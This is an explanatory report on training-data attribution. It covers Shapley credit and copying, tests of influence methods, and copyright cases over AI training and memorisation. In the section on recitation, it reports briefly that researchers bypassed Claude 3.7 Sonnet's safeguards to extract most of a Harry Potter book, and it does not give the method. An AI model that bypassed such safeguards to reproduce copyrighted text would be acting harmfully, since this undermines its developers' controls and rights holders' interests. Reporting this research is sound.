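Web pages are easy to copy, and under the Shapley value an owner can gain credit by copying her own page. Suppose Dora posts her page about the mountain again under another name. Three pages now give the height, and each arrives first in one-third of the orders. Dora's share of the credit for that fact rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and Evan's falls to 1/3, although the copy adds no new information. If Dora had nine copies in total, her share would be nine-tenths. Fay would gain nothing by copying her page, because she already has all the credit for the bridge.

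*A Marketplace for Data* (2018) shows the same jump from 1/2 to 2/3 and concludes that Shapley fairness is "inadequate for freely replicable goods". An experiment in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) confirmed the effect on a trained model. One party supplied examples of the digits 0 and 8. The other supplied examples of 2 and 8, then resubmitted its data under up to four more names. The copying party's combined share rose with each copy, while the honest party's fell. The two parties' shares stayed equal when the researchers replaced accuracy with a measure of value designed to resist copying.

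An owner can also gain without copying anything, by splitting its data among shell companies. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this raises the owner's expected total if the payer treats each company as one contributor and the benefit of extra data tapers off in a particular way. The paper's remedy is to value every item separately and then add up the values of each owner's items. Splitting no longer helps, but Dora's second copy still counts as an item, so she still gets 2/3.

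Burnat and Davidson (2026) show in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* that no scheme can give every registered name its exact Shapley value and also prevent people from increasing their share by using false names. For example, if two owners' data are useful only together, each owner gets 1/2 of the credit. If one of them splits her data between two names and all three parts are necessary, each name gets 1/3, so her total rises to 2/3.

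Their alternative groups copies and near-copies into clusters and treats each cluster as one contributor. In their tests, owners who posted copies received 1.74 times what they would have received honestly under the ordinary Shapley value, but 0.96 times under this method. Clustering cannot catch someone who divides unrelated material among several names, because the items do not resemble each other. To detect this, the payer needs other evidence, such as links between accounts.

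*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) finds that two other scores, the leave-one-out effect and the Banzhaf value, do not reward copying when extra copies add nothing to the model. After Dora posts her second page, each of the three pages has a Banzhaf value of 1/4, so her total is still 1/2. But Evan's value drops from 1/2 to 1/4. If someone divides a fixed sum in proportion to these values, Dora's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Burnat and Davidson similarly warn that rescaling Banzhaf values can change whether a contributor gains by splitting.

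### What the axioms leave open

Whether Shapley shares are fair depends on choices that the axioms do not determine, the most important being what value to divide. Suppose people ask the model about the mountain a million times and about the bridge ten times. Value could mean facts learned or questions answered, and the resulting division would satisfy all four axioms either way. If it means facts learned, Fay's share is twice Dora's. If it means questions answered, Dora's share is 500,000 and Fay's is 10.

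Researchers also have to choose how to measure value. *Data Shapley* uses performance scores, while Wang and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that a model generates a particular output, because generative models have no obvious measure of accuracy. Suppose one artist's data make an image ten times as likely, another's make it twice as likely, and both together make it twenty times as likely. The first artist's share is 77% if value is the gain in the logarithm, but 71% if it is the gain in the probability itself.

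Somebody also has to decide who counts as a contributor. The model could not learn the height of the mountain without a developer to train it. If the developer is included in the calculation with Dora and Evan, the case has the same structure as the salmon pond, so the developer gets 2/3 and the page owners get 1/6 each. Dora's share falls by two-thirds, although her page and the model have not changed.

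The formula also doesn't consider fault or entitlement. If Evan had copied his page from Dora's without permission, he would still get half. Ferey and Dehez accept this limit, quoting the economist Peyton Young's remark that symmetry "calls for a judgment about what should be treated equally". They would use weights to reflect fault, and a payer could also use them to reflect ownership. Burnat and Davidson describe a version that gives originals priority over derivatives, but it needs reliable records of which came first. Ferey and Dehez argue more broadly that axioms make a disagreement easier to examine, since anyone who rejects the shares must reject a stated condition. That is true of the formula, but most disputes over training data would be about the weights and the value.

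A more technical difficulty is that the calculation depends on how a model trained on a small fraction of the data would behave. In the software licence example, 100 of the 5,000 copies are enough for the model to memorise the licence. Each copy's share is 1/5,000, and its credit comes only from the orders in which it is the hundredth copy added. On average, only about 2% of the training data is in place at that point, and a model trained on so little may behave quite unlike the real one. Lee and colleagues note that language models produce meaningful results only with enough data. Banzhaf values and some related measures give small groups less weight, but they do not satisfy all the axioms, so a developer who used them could no longer argue that the axioms require those shares.

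## How accurate are attribution scores?

An attribution score can be wrong in several ways, and no single check catches them all. Researchers can remove data, retrain the model and see whether the scores predicted the result. They can check whether the scores for a known fact or habit of speech lead back to the documents that contain it. They can also repeat the training with different random choices to see whether an item's effect stays the same, or score the same items with several methods and compare the answers. A text search, for example, might pass the second check by finding every page that states a fact, but fail the first because it doesn't predict what the model would do without those pages.

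### Predicting the results of retraining

The usual test against retraining is the linear datamodeling score. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, set out the procedure:

1. Draw many random groups of training items, all the same size, such as 1% of the data.
2. For each group, train a model on everything else and measure its loss on the output of interest.
3. Predict the effect of removing each group by adding up its members' attribution scores.
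4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements.

A rank correlation of 1 means that the predictions put the groups in the right order, and 0 means that the predicted and actual orders are unrelated. Ilyas and Engstrom tested TRAK and EK-FAC, two of the best-known methods, on an image classifier and found a correlation of only about 0.25. If the effects follow a bell curve, a method with that correlation puts two groups in the right order about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On a language model with two billion parameters, fine-tuned to follow instructions, the methods did no better than chance. The test was hard for TRAK because it is designed to predict the average result of many training runs, and Ilyas and Engstrom measured the result of one particular run.

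The linear datamodeling score depends only on the order of the effects, not their size. For the model that predicts the mean of 2, 4, 6 and 12, the influence function predicts that removing the 6 and the 12 will raise the loss on a test value of 10 by 6, but the true rise is 16.5. It also gets the size of the effect wrong for each of the other five pairs that could be removed. Its score is still a perfect 1, because it puts all six pairs in the right order. A royalty scheme that paid in proportion to those estimates would pay the wrong amounts.

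A high correlation also proves very little about any one item. Suppose a training set has 1,000 items with effects of equal size, half of them helpful and half harmful. If a method scored 999 of them perfectly and gave the last one the wrong sign, the correlation would fall only from 1 to about 0.998. If that item was helpful, the method would wrongly list its owner as having hindered an output that she had helped to produce.

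The use of random groups is another limitation, because a method that predicts the effect of removing them may fail on a single author's works. An author's novels resemble each other much more than 500 random images do, so they are more likely to duplicate or depend on one another. Engineers who want to repair a model face a similar problem because they remove the highest-scoring items rather than random ones.

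### Removing grammar and facts on purpose

Retraining can also test whether the highest-scoring items contain what the model learned. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) chose a grammatical pattern or a fact, then trained one model on a full collection of text and another on the same text without the sentences that contained it. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, that model must have learned it from the removed sentences, so an accurate attribution method should rank those sentences highly.

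The researchers trained GPT-2-type models, which are small by current standards, on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. They tested four grammatical patterns using pairs of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A model passed if it gave the correct sentence the higher probability. To test facts, they used relations between two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. Their main collection, of public-domain and freely licensed text, contained few of these facts, so they trained a further model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

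Removing the sentences that contained a grammatical pattern usually stopped the model from learning it. With 5.6 billion tokens of training data, the full model chose correctly between sentences like "I'm not playing anymore" and "I'm playing anymore" 86% of the time. The model trained without the pattern was correct 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The exception was the pattern in "There are few cars", which the larger models learned even after the researchers had removed the sentences containing it. The researchers suspect their filter missed some.

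Facts were much harder to remove. The researchers deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both names, along with many that mentioned only one. Among the facts that Wikipedia supported, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The full model had learned about 660 of these facts, and the filtered model failed on 261, so it still answered about 60% correctly. Some of those answers may be lucky guesses from the test's fixed list of choices, and some supporting sentences may have used forms of the names that the filter did not recognise. But the result also fits the legal idea of overdetermination. If a model can work out a fact from other text, the sentences that state it are not but-for causes of the answer, and low scores for them may be accurate.

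Sindlinger and colleagues then tested the attribution methods only on cases that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. They compared BM25, a text search method, with TrackStar, K-FAC (a simpler form of EK-FAC) and a plain comparison of gradients. Each method ranked about five million training sentences by how much more each one supported the correct sentence than the incorrect one. For the models trained on the most text, the table gives the share of the top ten sentences that contained the pattern or fact.

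| What the model had learned | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | Up to 86% | Lower |
| "Which girls ran?" | Up to 51% | About the same |
| "I'm not playing anymore" | Up to 51% | Lower |
| "The boy hurt himself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, mixed text | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar did best on the facts, while the plain comparison of gradients was the weakest throughout. BM25 got a perfect result for "himself" because the two test sentences differ only in that word, so a text search only has to look for it. Its poor result on facts is partly an effect of the test, because comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany", for example, leaves BM25 with little to search for except "France". It did much better when the researchers ranked sentences for the correct answer alone.

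Ranking training data without an incorrect sentence for comparison is closer to real use, since a songwriter who wants to trace a generated song has no matching "incorrect" song. For the facts and two of the patterns, the influence methods gave similar rankings with or without the incorrect sentence. For the "himself" and "anymore" patterns, they found the right training data only when the incorrect sentence was included.

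A sentence without the pattern is not necessarily a mistake. Many of the others in the top ten were related to it, as "the boy hurt his knee" is to "the boy hurt himself", and could have helped the model learn. The results for facts were less clear. In K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences contained only one of the two names, and 19% contained both. About 22% were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers blame these fragments on an adjustment that favours very short texts. The experiment does not show whether any of these sentences influenced the answer, because nobody retrained the model without them.

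Sindlinger and colleagues trained only one model for each setting, so they could not measure how much the results depended on chance. They warn that mistaken scores could lead to unfair compensation, unwarranted blame or the removal of the wrong data.

### Finding the document that states a fact

Earlier studies of larger models had also found that the documents that influence an answer are not always the ones that state the fact. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* introduced TrackStar and compared it with BM25 on 5,415 facts and 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia. On average, only two or three of those sentences stated each fact, and BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding them.

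TrackStar was better at finding text that changed the model. The test gave the finished model one extra training step on a sentence that a method had ranked in its top ten, then measured how much more likely the correct answer became. This suits gradient methods, because their formulas calculate roughly the effect of a single training step, and it measures the effect of adding a sentence rather than removing one. As models grew and trained on more text, the sentences that influenced an answer were more likely to be ones that stated the fact.

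The size of the search made a large difference in the same experiments. TRAK scored 0.401 when picking out the right sentence from about 300 others, on a scale where 1 means that a correct sentence always comes first and 0.5 that it always comes second. It scored 0.001 when searching all 19.6 million sentences. Results from a short list of candidates are therefore a poor guide to how a method will perform on a real training set.

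*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) used EK-FAC to rank five million documents for questions put to two commercial language models. The answer appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of the factual questions with the 7-billion-parameter model and for 30% with the 35-billion-parameter model. The top 500 are only 0.01% of the documents, so the scores carried information. But the top 500 could easily have left out a contributor whose page supplied the answer.

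These percentages reflect more than the methods' errors, because the researchers could score only a sample of the training data. If the sample did not contain the answer, no method could have found it. The larger model was also given more obscure questions, such as when Yale's Beinecke Library opened, which may explain its lower percentage.

For questions that needed arithmetic or algebra, the answers almost never appeared in the 500 most influential documents, even though a search found documents that contained them. The influential documents often explained a method instead. For example, on 20 questions that required calculating the slope of a line, the top 100 documents included code or mathematics showing the method for 16 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. A search for documents that state the answer would have given no credit to the people who wrote those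 explanations.

Yu and colleagues avoided the problem of an incomplete sample by fine-tuning a language model on facts they had made up, so they knew exactly which documents stated each fact. When only one document stated each fact, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time and EK-FAC did so 70% of the time. But when 50 differently worded documents stated each fact, TRAK placed fewer than 10% of them in its top 50 and EK-FAC placed 45%. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the questions reduced TRAK's accuracy almost to zero.

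Much of this failure could be fixed, because the gradients contained the evidence but the usual calculation obscured it. Only a few words in each document carried the fact, and the calculation averaged their influence with that of all the other words. Yu and colleagues switched to their alternative loss, based on the odds, and then used only the highest-scoring words in each document. Together these changes raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. In one case, a plain comparison of gradients found all of the correct documents, up from 1%.

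Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) also used invented material in *DataDignity*, but tested text searches and trained ranking tools instead of influence functions. They trained nine language models on 3,537 fabricated encyclopaedia articles and asked the models questions about the articles, some in disguised or indirect wording. They also wrote decoys that kept an article's subject and style but deleted or changed the facts needed for the answer. The best ordinary search put a correct source in its top ten 37.3% of the time, and a ranking model trained for the task raised this to 52.2%. They present their method as a way to find a document that supports an answer, and treat that document's effect on training as a separate question.

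### Twelve methods and four kinds of answer

When methods rank training examples differently for the same output, at most one ranking can be right. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, measured how often methods disagree. They compared twelve methods on seven language models and five tasks, including mathematics, programming and reading comprehension. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal signals, similarity in meaning as measured by a separate model, or shared words.

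For each combination of model and task, the researchers scored 1,000 random training documents and compared the rankings. Agreement between families was low. The rankings from gradients and from similarity of meaning were almost unrelated, and this pattern changed little from one model to another. Even within the gradient family, adding the curvature correction produced a ranking almost uncorrelated with the original.

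Schoenegger and Roth also tried an easier comparison. For each pair of documents, they tested whether one method's scores could predict which document another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Predictions were consistently right more than 75% of the time only when both methods belonged to the same family. Between families, only methods based on shared words and those based on similar meaning predicted each other's rankings correctly more than 65% of the time.

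Even these figures may make the methods look better than they are. The researchers fitted the prediction separately for each output, so a method that ranked every pair in reverse would count as a perfect predictor. That is reasonable for testing whether two methods use the same information, but a songwriter would not accept a reversed ranking as agreement about who deserves credit.

The study had no correct answer to compare the methods with, so it cannot show which family is best. Some of the disagreement is also legitimate, because a search for shared words and an estimate of the effect of retraining measure different things. In individual cases, the researchers found that BM25 often matched documents because they shared a standard set of instructions, while gradient methods grouped documents that called for similar kinds of answer.

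In a dispute, however, this variety lets each side choose the method it uses. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports their claim, even after other methods had given a negative result. A lyricist whose words reappear in a generated song would prefer a text search, and the developer could answer with a gradient method that ranks the lyrics low. Both could report their results accurately but leave out the methods they had tried first. The two sides could limit this by agreeing on a question and a method before anyone calculates a score.

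### The same data, a different model

The effect that attribution methods try to estimate can itself be uncertain, because training starts from random parameters and uses the data in a random order. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) studied this with image classifiers trained on only 150 handwritten digits or 500 photographs, few enough to leave out each image in turn.

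In one study, researchers trained ten models with each image and ten without it, and kept five copies of each model from the end of training. They then calculated a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they saw. Researchers usually treat an effect as real only if this is below 0.05. The average p-value was 0.33 for images of digits and 0.69 for photographs. For most pairs of a training image and a test image, even actually retraining the models could not show that the training image had any effect on the result for the test image.

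The random starting parameters caused most of this variation. When the researchers kept the starting parameters fixed and changed only how the images were grouped during training, the average p-value for the digits fell to 0.025. It rose again to 0.79 when they switched to a more complex type of model.

Scores can also look more certain than they should. One simple method, which compares only the directions of two gradients, had an average p-value of 0.003 on the digits, compared with 0.33 for retraining itself. An expert witness who got the same answer from this method on several models would seem convincing, even though the effect might appear in some training runs and not in others. Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting a score only if the item's effect is consistent across runs, which they found was rare but did happen in most of their experiments.

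Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, accept that single items have noisy effects but are more hopeful about measuring them. They treat training as a draw from a range of possible models, so removing an item shifts the whole range slightly. They describe leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy" and argue that enough training runs would reveal the shift.

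Measuring the effect of one contribution can take a very large number of training runs. Suppose that including a ballad raises a generated song's log-probability by 3 on average, but that it varies between runs with a standard deviation of 30. If a developer trains n models with the ballad and n without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 30 × √(2/n) from chance alone. Reducing that to 1.5, half the size of the effect, takes 800 models of each kind. If the effect were a tenth as large, the same relative precision would take 80,000 of each.

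Noise in the retraining also makes good methods look bad. If chance accounts for four-fifths of the variation in the measured effects, even a method that predicted every true effect exactly would have a correlation of only about 0.45 with the measurements. This may partly explain why the two studies disagree. Nguyen and colleagues found that the average scores from the methods they tested did not correlate with the average effects of retraining, whereas Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that common methods can approximate the range of results well. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the scores matched the effect of one additional training step much better than the effect of retraining from scratch, which offers another possible explanation.

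An item's average effect can also hide its effect on individual models. In a simple example by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, removing one data point barely changed the average prediction but made the retrained models disagree with one another much more. That point would seem unimportant under the linear datamodeling score, which measures only changes in the average. Likewise, a ballad might make a song much more likely in half of all training runs and much less likely in the other half. Its average effect would be close to zero even though it strongly affected every model.

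### Holding the training run fixed

Ilyas and Engstrom separate the two sources of error with a formula for the average squared error over many runs:

average squared error = (prediction − average result)² + variance of the result between runs

A better method can reduce the first term, the estimation error, but no method can reduce the second, because nothing in the data determines how a new run will differ from the average. If the second term dominates, there is no stable answer unless someone specifies which run they mean.

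Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, keeps the random choices of one training run fixed, so the model changes only if the data change. When they removed random groups containing 1% of the data, MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation with the actual results of 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a two-billion-parameter language model. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes almost exactly, whereas the predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were of the wrong order of magnitude.

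This is the strongest evidence that attribution can be accurate, and it shows that the usual methods perform poorly largely because of their approximations. But tracing each output costs three to five times as much as training the model. For a model that cost $10 million to train, tracing a single song would cost $30 million to $50 million. The tests on language models also covered only fine-tuning, which uses far less data than the original training.

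MAGIC also requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and many ordinary ones do not. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training the model for a few hundred steps first and tracing only what happens afterwards, but the method then cannot be used to credit anyone for work the model used in those early steps.

Fixing the run suits some legal questions better than others. Under the but-for test, a person harmed by a model would ask about the model the company actually released, and a fixed run gives a definite answer. But that answer may depend on random choices that had nothing to do with anyone's contribution. Two songwriters with equally useful songs could receive different scores because of the order in which the computer shuffled the songs. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging the results over several fixed runs would answer the broader question of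 what an item usually does, but would take several times as much computation.

### One song or a whole catalogue

MAGIC's near-perfect scores come from tests on groups of training examples, where errors on individual examples can partly cancel out. For the image classifier, a random 1% of the training data is 500 images. Deng and colleagues, who studied methods that follow the training run, instead tested their AdamW formula on single items, each left out of one training step.

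The rank correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.84 for GPT-2. For a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, they ranged from 0.28 with the largest training steps to 0.67 with the smallest. For a small image classifier, they ranged from 0.09 to 0.79. Chance had almost no effect in these experiments, so most of the remaining error came from the formula. A developer can get quite accurate scores for single items under favourable conditions, but the same formula may be nearly useless for a model trained with larger steps.

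The effect of a group of works is easier to measure by retraining because it is larger relative to the noise. If one ballad raises the song's log-probability by 3 and ten similar ballads together raise it by 30, eight models of each kind are enough to detect the group's effect as reliably as 800 of each kind could detect the single ballad's. A publisher with a large catalogue might therefore be able to prove its influence by retraining, without using attribution scores, but an individual songwriter usually could not.

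However, adding up the members' scores becomes less reliable as the group grows. Even MAGIC's accuracy fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20%. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) point out in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* that addition also ignores interactions between items, so it can count the same information several times when a group contains near-duplicates.

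The sum can also be too low. In the software licence example, the 5,000 correct scores of zero add up to a prediction that deleting every copy would change nothing, but the model would no longer know the licence. Tailor and colleagues avoid adding scores by scoring a group as a whole, based on how much more uncertain the model's prediction would become without it. Their score has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the group made an output more or less likely.

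## What have courts made of a single work's contribution?

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama language models on their books without permission. Part of Meta's defence was a leave-one-out argument. According to one of Meta's expert witnesses, training on a single book changed a model's performance on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) by less than 0.06%, "a meaningless change no different from noise" (*Vanity Fair*, quoted in an April 2025 post on the blog nickmvincent).

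The 0.06% figure is hard to interpret without details of the experiment. The post cites AI researcher Lucas Beyer, who pointed out that such a number depends on model size, training length, the choice of benchmarks and the variation between runs. On a test with 1,000 questions, 0.06% is less than one answer.

An effect of 0.06% is also large compared with a single book's share of the training text. A novel of 100,000 words comes to about 130,000 tokens, or one part in 115 million of the 15 trillion tokens in Llama 3's training set. The effect would be nearly 70,000 times that share. A test that cannot detect anything smaller would miss the effect of almost any book, including one that contributed far more than its share.

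The claim that one book adds nothing does not imply that all the books together add nothing. If each book added 0.06% and the effects were additive, 1,667 books would account for a model's whole score. At a hundredth of that effect, about 167,000 books would be enough, and Meta had downloaded collections containing millions of works. Real effects are not additive, because a model can learn many of the same things from different books, but this overlap also makes each book look less important when it is removed alone.

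The nickmvincent post argues that no technical method can determine how many works to test together. In its view, the right group depends on which creators can bargain together, so the 0.06% figure matters only if every author acts alone. At the other extreme, a coalition of everyone who had ever written anything could claim credit for all of the model's performance. The post favours measuring the value of whole economic sectors, firms or interest groups. This makes sense for a negotiation, but each author owns a separate copyright, and a court needs a legal reason to consider the books together.

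### Too little to be worth licensing

American copyright law allows some copying without permission as fair use. The most important of the four fair use factors is usually the effect on the market for the original. The authors said that Meta had deprived them of fees for licensing their books as training data. In its *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Meta argued that no market for such licences was likely to form because each work's contribution was so small.

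Meta argued, citing a declaration by its expert, Dr Ungar, that each book makes an "infinitesimally small and negligible contribution" to a model's performance, so its value as training data is tiny. The licensing rights mostly belong to individual authors, so a developer would need hundreds of thousands or even millions of negotiations, and each would cost too much for what the developer got in return.

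Suppose a book is worth $5 to a developer and a negotiation costs $500. Nobody would license that book alone, but a publisher with 10,000 similar titles could offer $50,000 worth of books in one negotiation. In a footnote to *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), the plaintiffs objected that Meta had ignored this kind of collective licence. Publishers could obtain their authors' consent and negotiate for all of them.

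The authors also relied on Meta's internal documents. A June 2024 plan was to license 10–20% of the text for Llama 4, and another document included an estimate that a typical deal took about six weeks to close. A third included a warning that if Meta licensed a single book, "we won't be able to lean into the fair use strategy". Meta replied that the plans concerned relatively small amounts of data that it could not get otherwise, and that licensing the tens of trillions of tokens an advanced model needs would exceed any reasonable budget.

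Meta's argument is stronger for the web as a whole than for books. Nobody represents the people who wrote most web pages, while most of the plaintiffs' books had publishers who could in principle bargain for many authors at once. But publishers generally did not hold the AI training rights, and no organisation licensed them collectively.

### Comparing worlds with and without the books

Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in June 2025 without relying on how little each book contributed. His opinion, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), never mentions the 0.06% figure. He held that it did not matter whether a licensing market existed, because training was a highly transformative use, with a very different purpose from the books themselves. The law does not count lost fees for such a use as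 market harm. Otherwise a copyright owner could always claim the fee for whatever use was in dispute, and the market-harm factor would favour the owner in every case.

Chhabria nevertheless found Meta's prediction about the market hard to believe. Even if one book was worth too little to negotiate over, he expected developers to want licences for large numbers of books at once. Meta had itself discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. In October 2022 it had also downloaded an entire pirate library, LibGen, to test whether its works were useful for training.

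Meta and Chhabria used overlapping parts of Ungar's expert declaration to support two compatible points. Meta had cited paragraphs 42 to 44 to show that one book's contribution was negligible, and Chhabria cited paragraphs 42 to 48 to show that models work better when developers train them on more high-quality text.

Chhabria was most concerned about market dilution, in which people use a model to produce so many competing books that human authors lose sales. He wrote that a court should measure it by comparing the present with "a world where LLMs weren't trained on copyrighted books". This is a but-for test applied to all copyrighted books together, much like aggregate causation. If the comparison removed only one author's books, the model would probably write rival novels just as well, and hardly any author could prove dilution. Chhabria's approach avoids that result, as the Supreme Court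 did in *Paroline* when it refused to treat a very small share as no share at all.

The existing test for fair use somewhat supports this approach, because a judge must consider what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became "unrestricted and widespread". But that means considering many copiers together, whereas Chhabria also considers many authors' works together. His wording is not entirely consistent. In a list of unanswered questions, he asks how the threat to the plaintiffs' books would differ if developers could not copy "those books", which a future defendant could read as a comparison that removes only the plaintiffs' own works.

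The authors lost because they presented almost no evidence of dilution. They did not show that Llama could write competing books, that such books took sales from theirs, or that training on copyrighted books made the dilution worse. The ruling binds only these thirteen authors, and Chhabria wrote that authors with better evidence would often win.

Another judge in the same district, William Alsup, had rejected the dilution argument two days earlier in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. He compared the competition from AI with the competition that might follow from teaching schoolchildren to write well, which copyright law does not prevent. If he is right, the books' contribution to competing works is irrelevant, however large. Chhabria thought the comparison did not fit because one person can use a model to produce countless books with very little time or creativity.

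### A share of the infringer's profits

When copying is not fair use, a court has to decide how much the infringer owes. Under section 504(b) of the US Copyright Act, the owner can recover any losses, plus any of the infringer's profits that are "attributable to the infringement" and not already counted in those losses. To establish the profits, the owner only has to prove the infringer's gross revenue. The infringer must then prove its expenses and show how much of the profit came from something other than the copied work. Uncertainty about the work's contribution therefore tends to cost the infringer money, whereas in an ordinary injury case, uncertainty about what caused the harm usually means the victim loses.

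The leading case on dividing profits, *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures* (1940), concerned *Letty Lynton*, a film starring Joan Crawford that copied from a play. The trial judge awarded the playwrights the film's entire profit, about $587,000. An appeals court cut the award to one-fifth of the profit, because the stars, the director and the studio's reputation had earned most of the money. Expert witnesses had put the play's share at no more than 12%, but the appeals judges chose a higher figure so that any error would favour the playwrights. The Supreme Court upheld the reduced award.

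A court can give this benefit of the doubt to one play in one film, but not to hundreds of thousands of books in one model. If it rounded each book's share of the profits up to 0.06%, the shares of 480,000 books would add up to 288 times the profits. The court would have to set the total for all the books first and then divide it among them.

A court might reject an author's claim before it considers how to divide the profits. In *Mackie v. Rieser* (2002), the Seattle Symphony used an artist's work without permission in a brochure advertising a concert series. A federal appeals court refused to give him any of the ticket revenue, because nobody could show that the artwork had led anyone to buy a ticket. An author who claimed part of a chatbot's subscription revenue would face the same objection. An accurate attribution score would not be enough to answer it, because the score measures the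 book's effect on the model rather than on customers.

Statutory damages avoid these calculations. If the owner registered the copyright in time, she can choose an award of $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, without proving any loss or profit. The court can consider the circumstances when it sets the amount, but even a work that contributed nothing measurable normally earns the minimum. Because the award is per work and the statute treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, an anthology of 200 poems may bring no more than a single novel.

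The settlement in *Bartz* also pays per work. Alsup had ruled that training Claude on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, according to *AI and copyright*, a review of the cases by the law firm Clifford Chance. Alsup gave the agreement preliminary approval in September 2025. The agreement covers about 482,000 books, so the payment is roughly $3,100 per book before lawyers' fees. Statutory damages for the same books could have ranged from about $360 million to more than $72 billion.

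Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. To qualify for payment, a book needed a timely copyright registration, among other things, so the list of eligible books reflects the owners' paperwork more than the books' influence on Claude. A forgotten thriller earns the same as a novel widely quoted online. Equal payment is a crude measure of influence, but it suits the wrong that Alsup identified, which was that Anthropic had copied each book without paying for it, whether or not a model learned anything from it.

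### When a model can recite the work

If a model writes out forty lines of one song, the problem that each work contributes very little largely disappears, because nearly all the wording comes from that song, however many others were in the training data. Overdetermination isn't a problem either, because the songwriter's copyright covers the lyrics on whichever web page the model learned them from.

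The evidence of memorisation in *Kadrey* was weak. Meta had trained Llama not to recite its training data. Even with prompts designed to make a model recite, Meta's expert could not get more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' expert got that much in 60% of her tests, using the version of Llama that recited best. A 50-token passage is about 0.04% of a 130,000-token novel.

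Chhabria compared this with an earlier case about Google Books, whose users could see scattered snippets totalling up to 16% of a book. The court in that case found no significant threat to the authors' income, but said that a continuous passage of the same length would raise a very different question.

Researchers have obtained much longer passages from famous books. In 2025 a team led by A. Feder Cooper gave openly available models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that the model would produce the next 50 exactly. For that probability to exceed 50%, the model has to give each correct token a probability of more than about 98.6% on average. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 passed the 50% mark for 42% of the first Harry Potter book, but for only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in the case against Meta.

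In January 2026, Cooper and other researchers reported similar tests on commercial chatbots. After they bypassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards, it produced 95.8% of the same Harry Potter book almost word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced 76.8% and 70.3% without a bypass, while GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4%. The share of a work that a model reproduces therefore depends heavily on the model and its safeguards, as well as on the work.

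Evidence of recitation mostly helps the owners of famous works, because models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their training data. Lesser-known authors are unlikely to find their own sentences in a model's output, so their best claim would be market dilution, which depends on the combined effect of all the books used in training. Chhabria doubted that AI would take many readers from Agatha Christie, but thought it could stop the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed.

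### Lyrics and photographs

In November 2025 a Munich court ruled in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a case brought by a German collecting society over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple requests. According to the law firm Clifford Chance, the court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics. The models did not store them as ordinary files, but the court thought it enough that the models could reproduce the lyrics almost word for word, and compared this with a compressed file that loses some detail. It also held that the European exception allowing computers to analyse copyrighted text did not cover memorisation. Clifford Chance expects an appeal to clarify how far the ruling extends.

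The Munich judges used the model's output as evidence of what had happened in training. They did not need to compare the model with one trained without the lyrics or to estimate what percentage of the model came from each song. Their reasoning would not help a songwriter whose work had shaped a model's style but never appeared in its output.

The High Court in London reached a different result the same month in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, which licenses photographs, argued that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was an illegal copy of its pictures. The judge found that the model did not store its training images, and recorded no evidence that it had memorised any particular one. Because the model contained no copy, it could not be an infringing copy under British law. Getty had dropped its claims about particular output images before the end of the trial, and the judge did not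 address whether the training was lawful. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because GEMA could point to recognisable lyrics, while Getty had no comparable evidence of a memorised photograph. Clifford Chance notes that connecting one work to an output can be hard when a training set contains billions of items, although a rare subject makes it easier. Fictional characters are an exception because the owner has rights in the character itself, so a recognisable picture of a cartoon character may infringe copyright even if nobody can trace it to a single training image.

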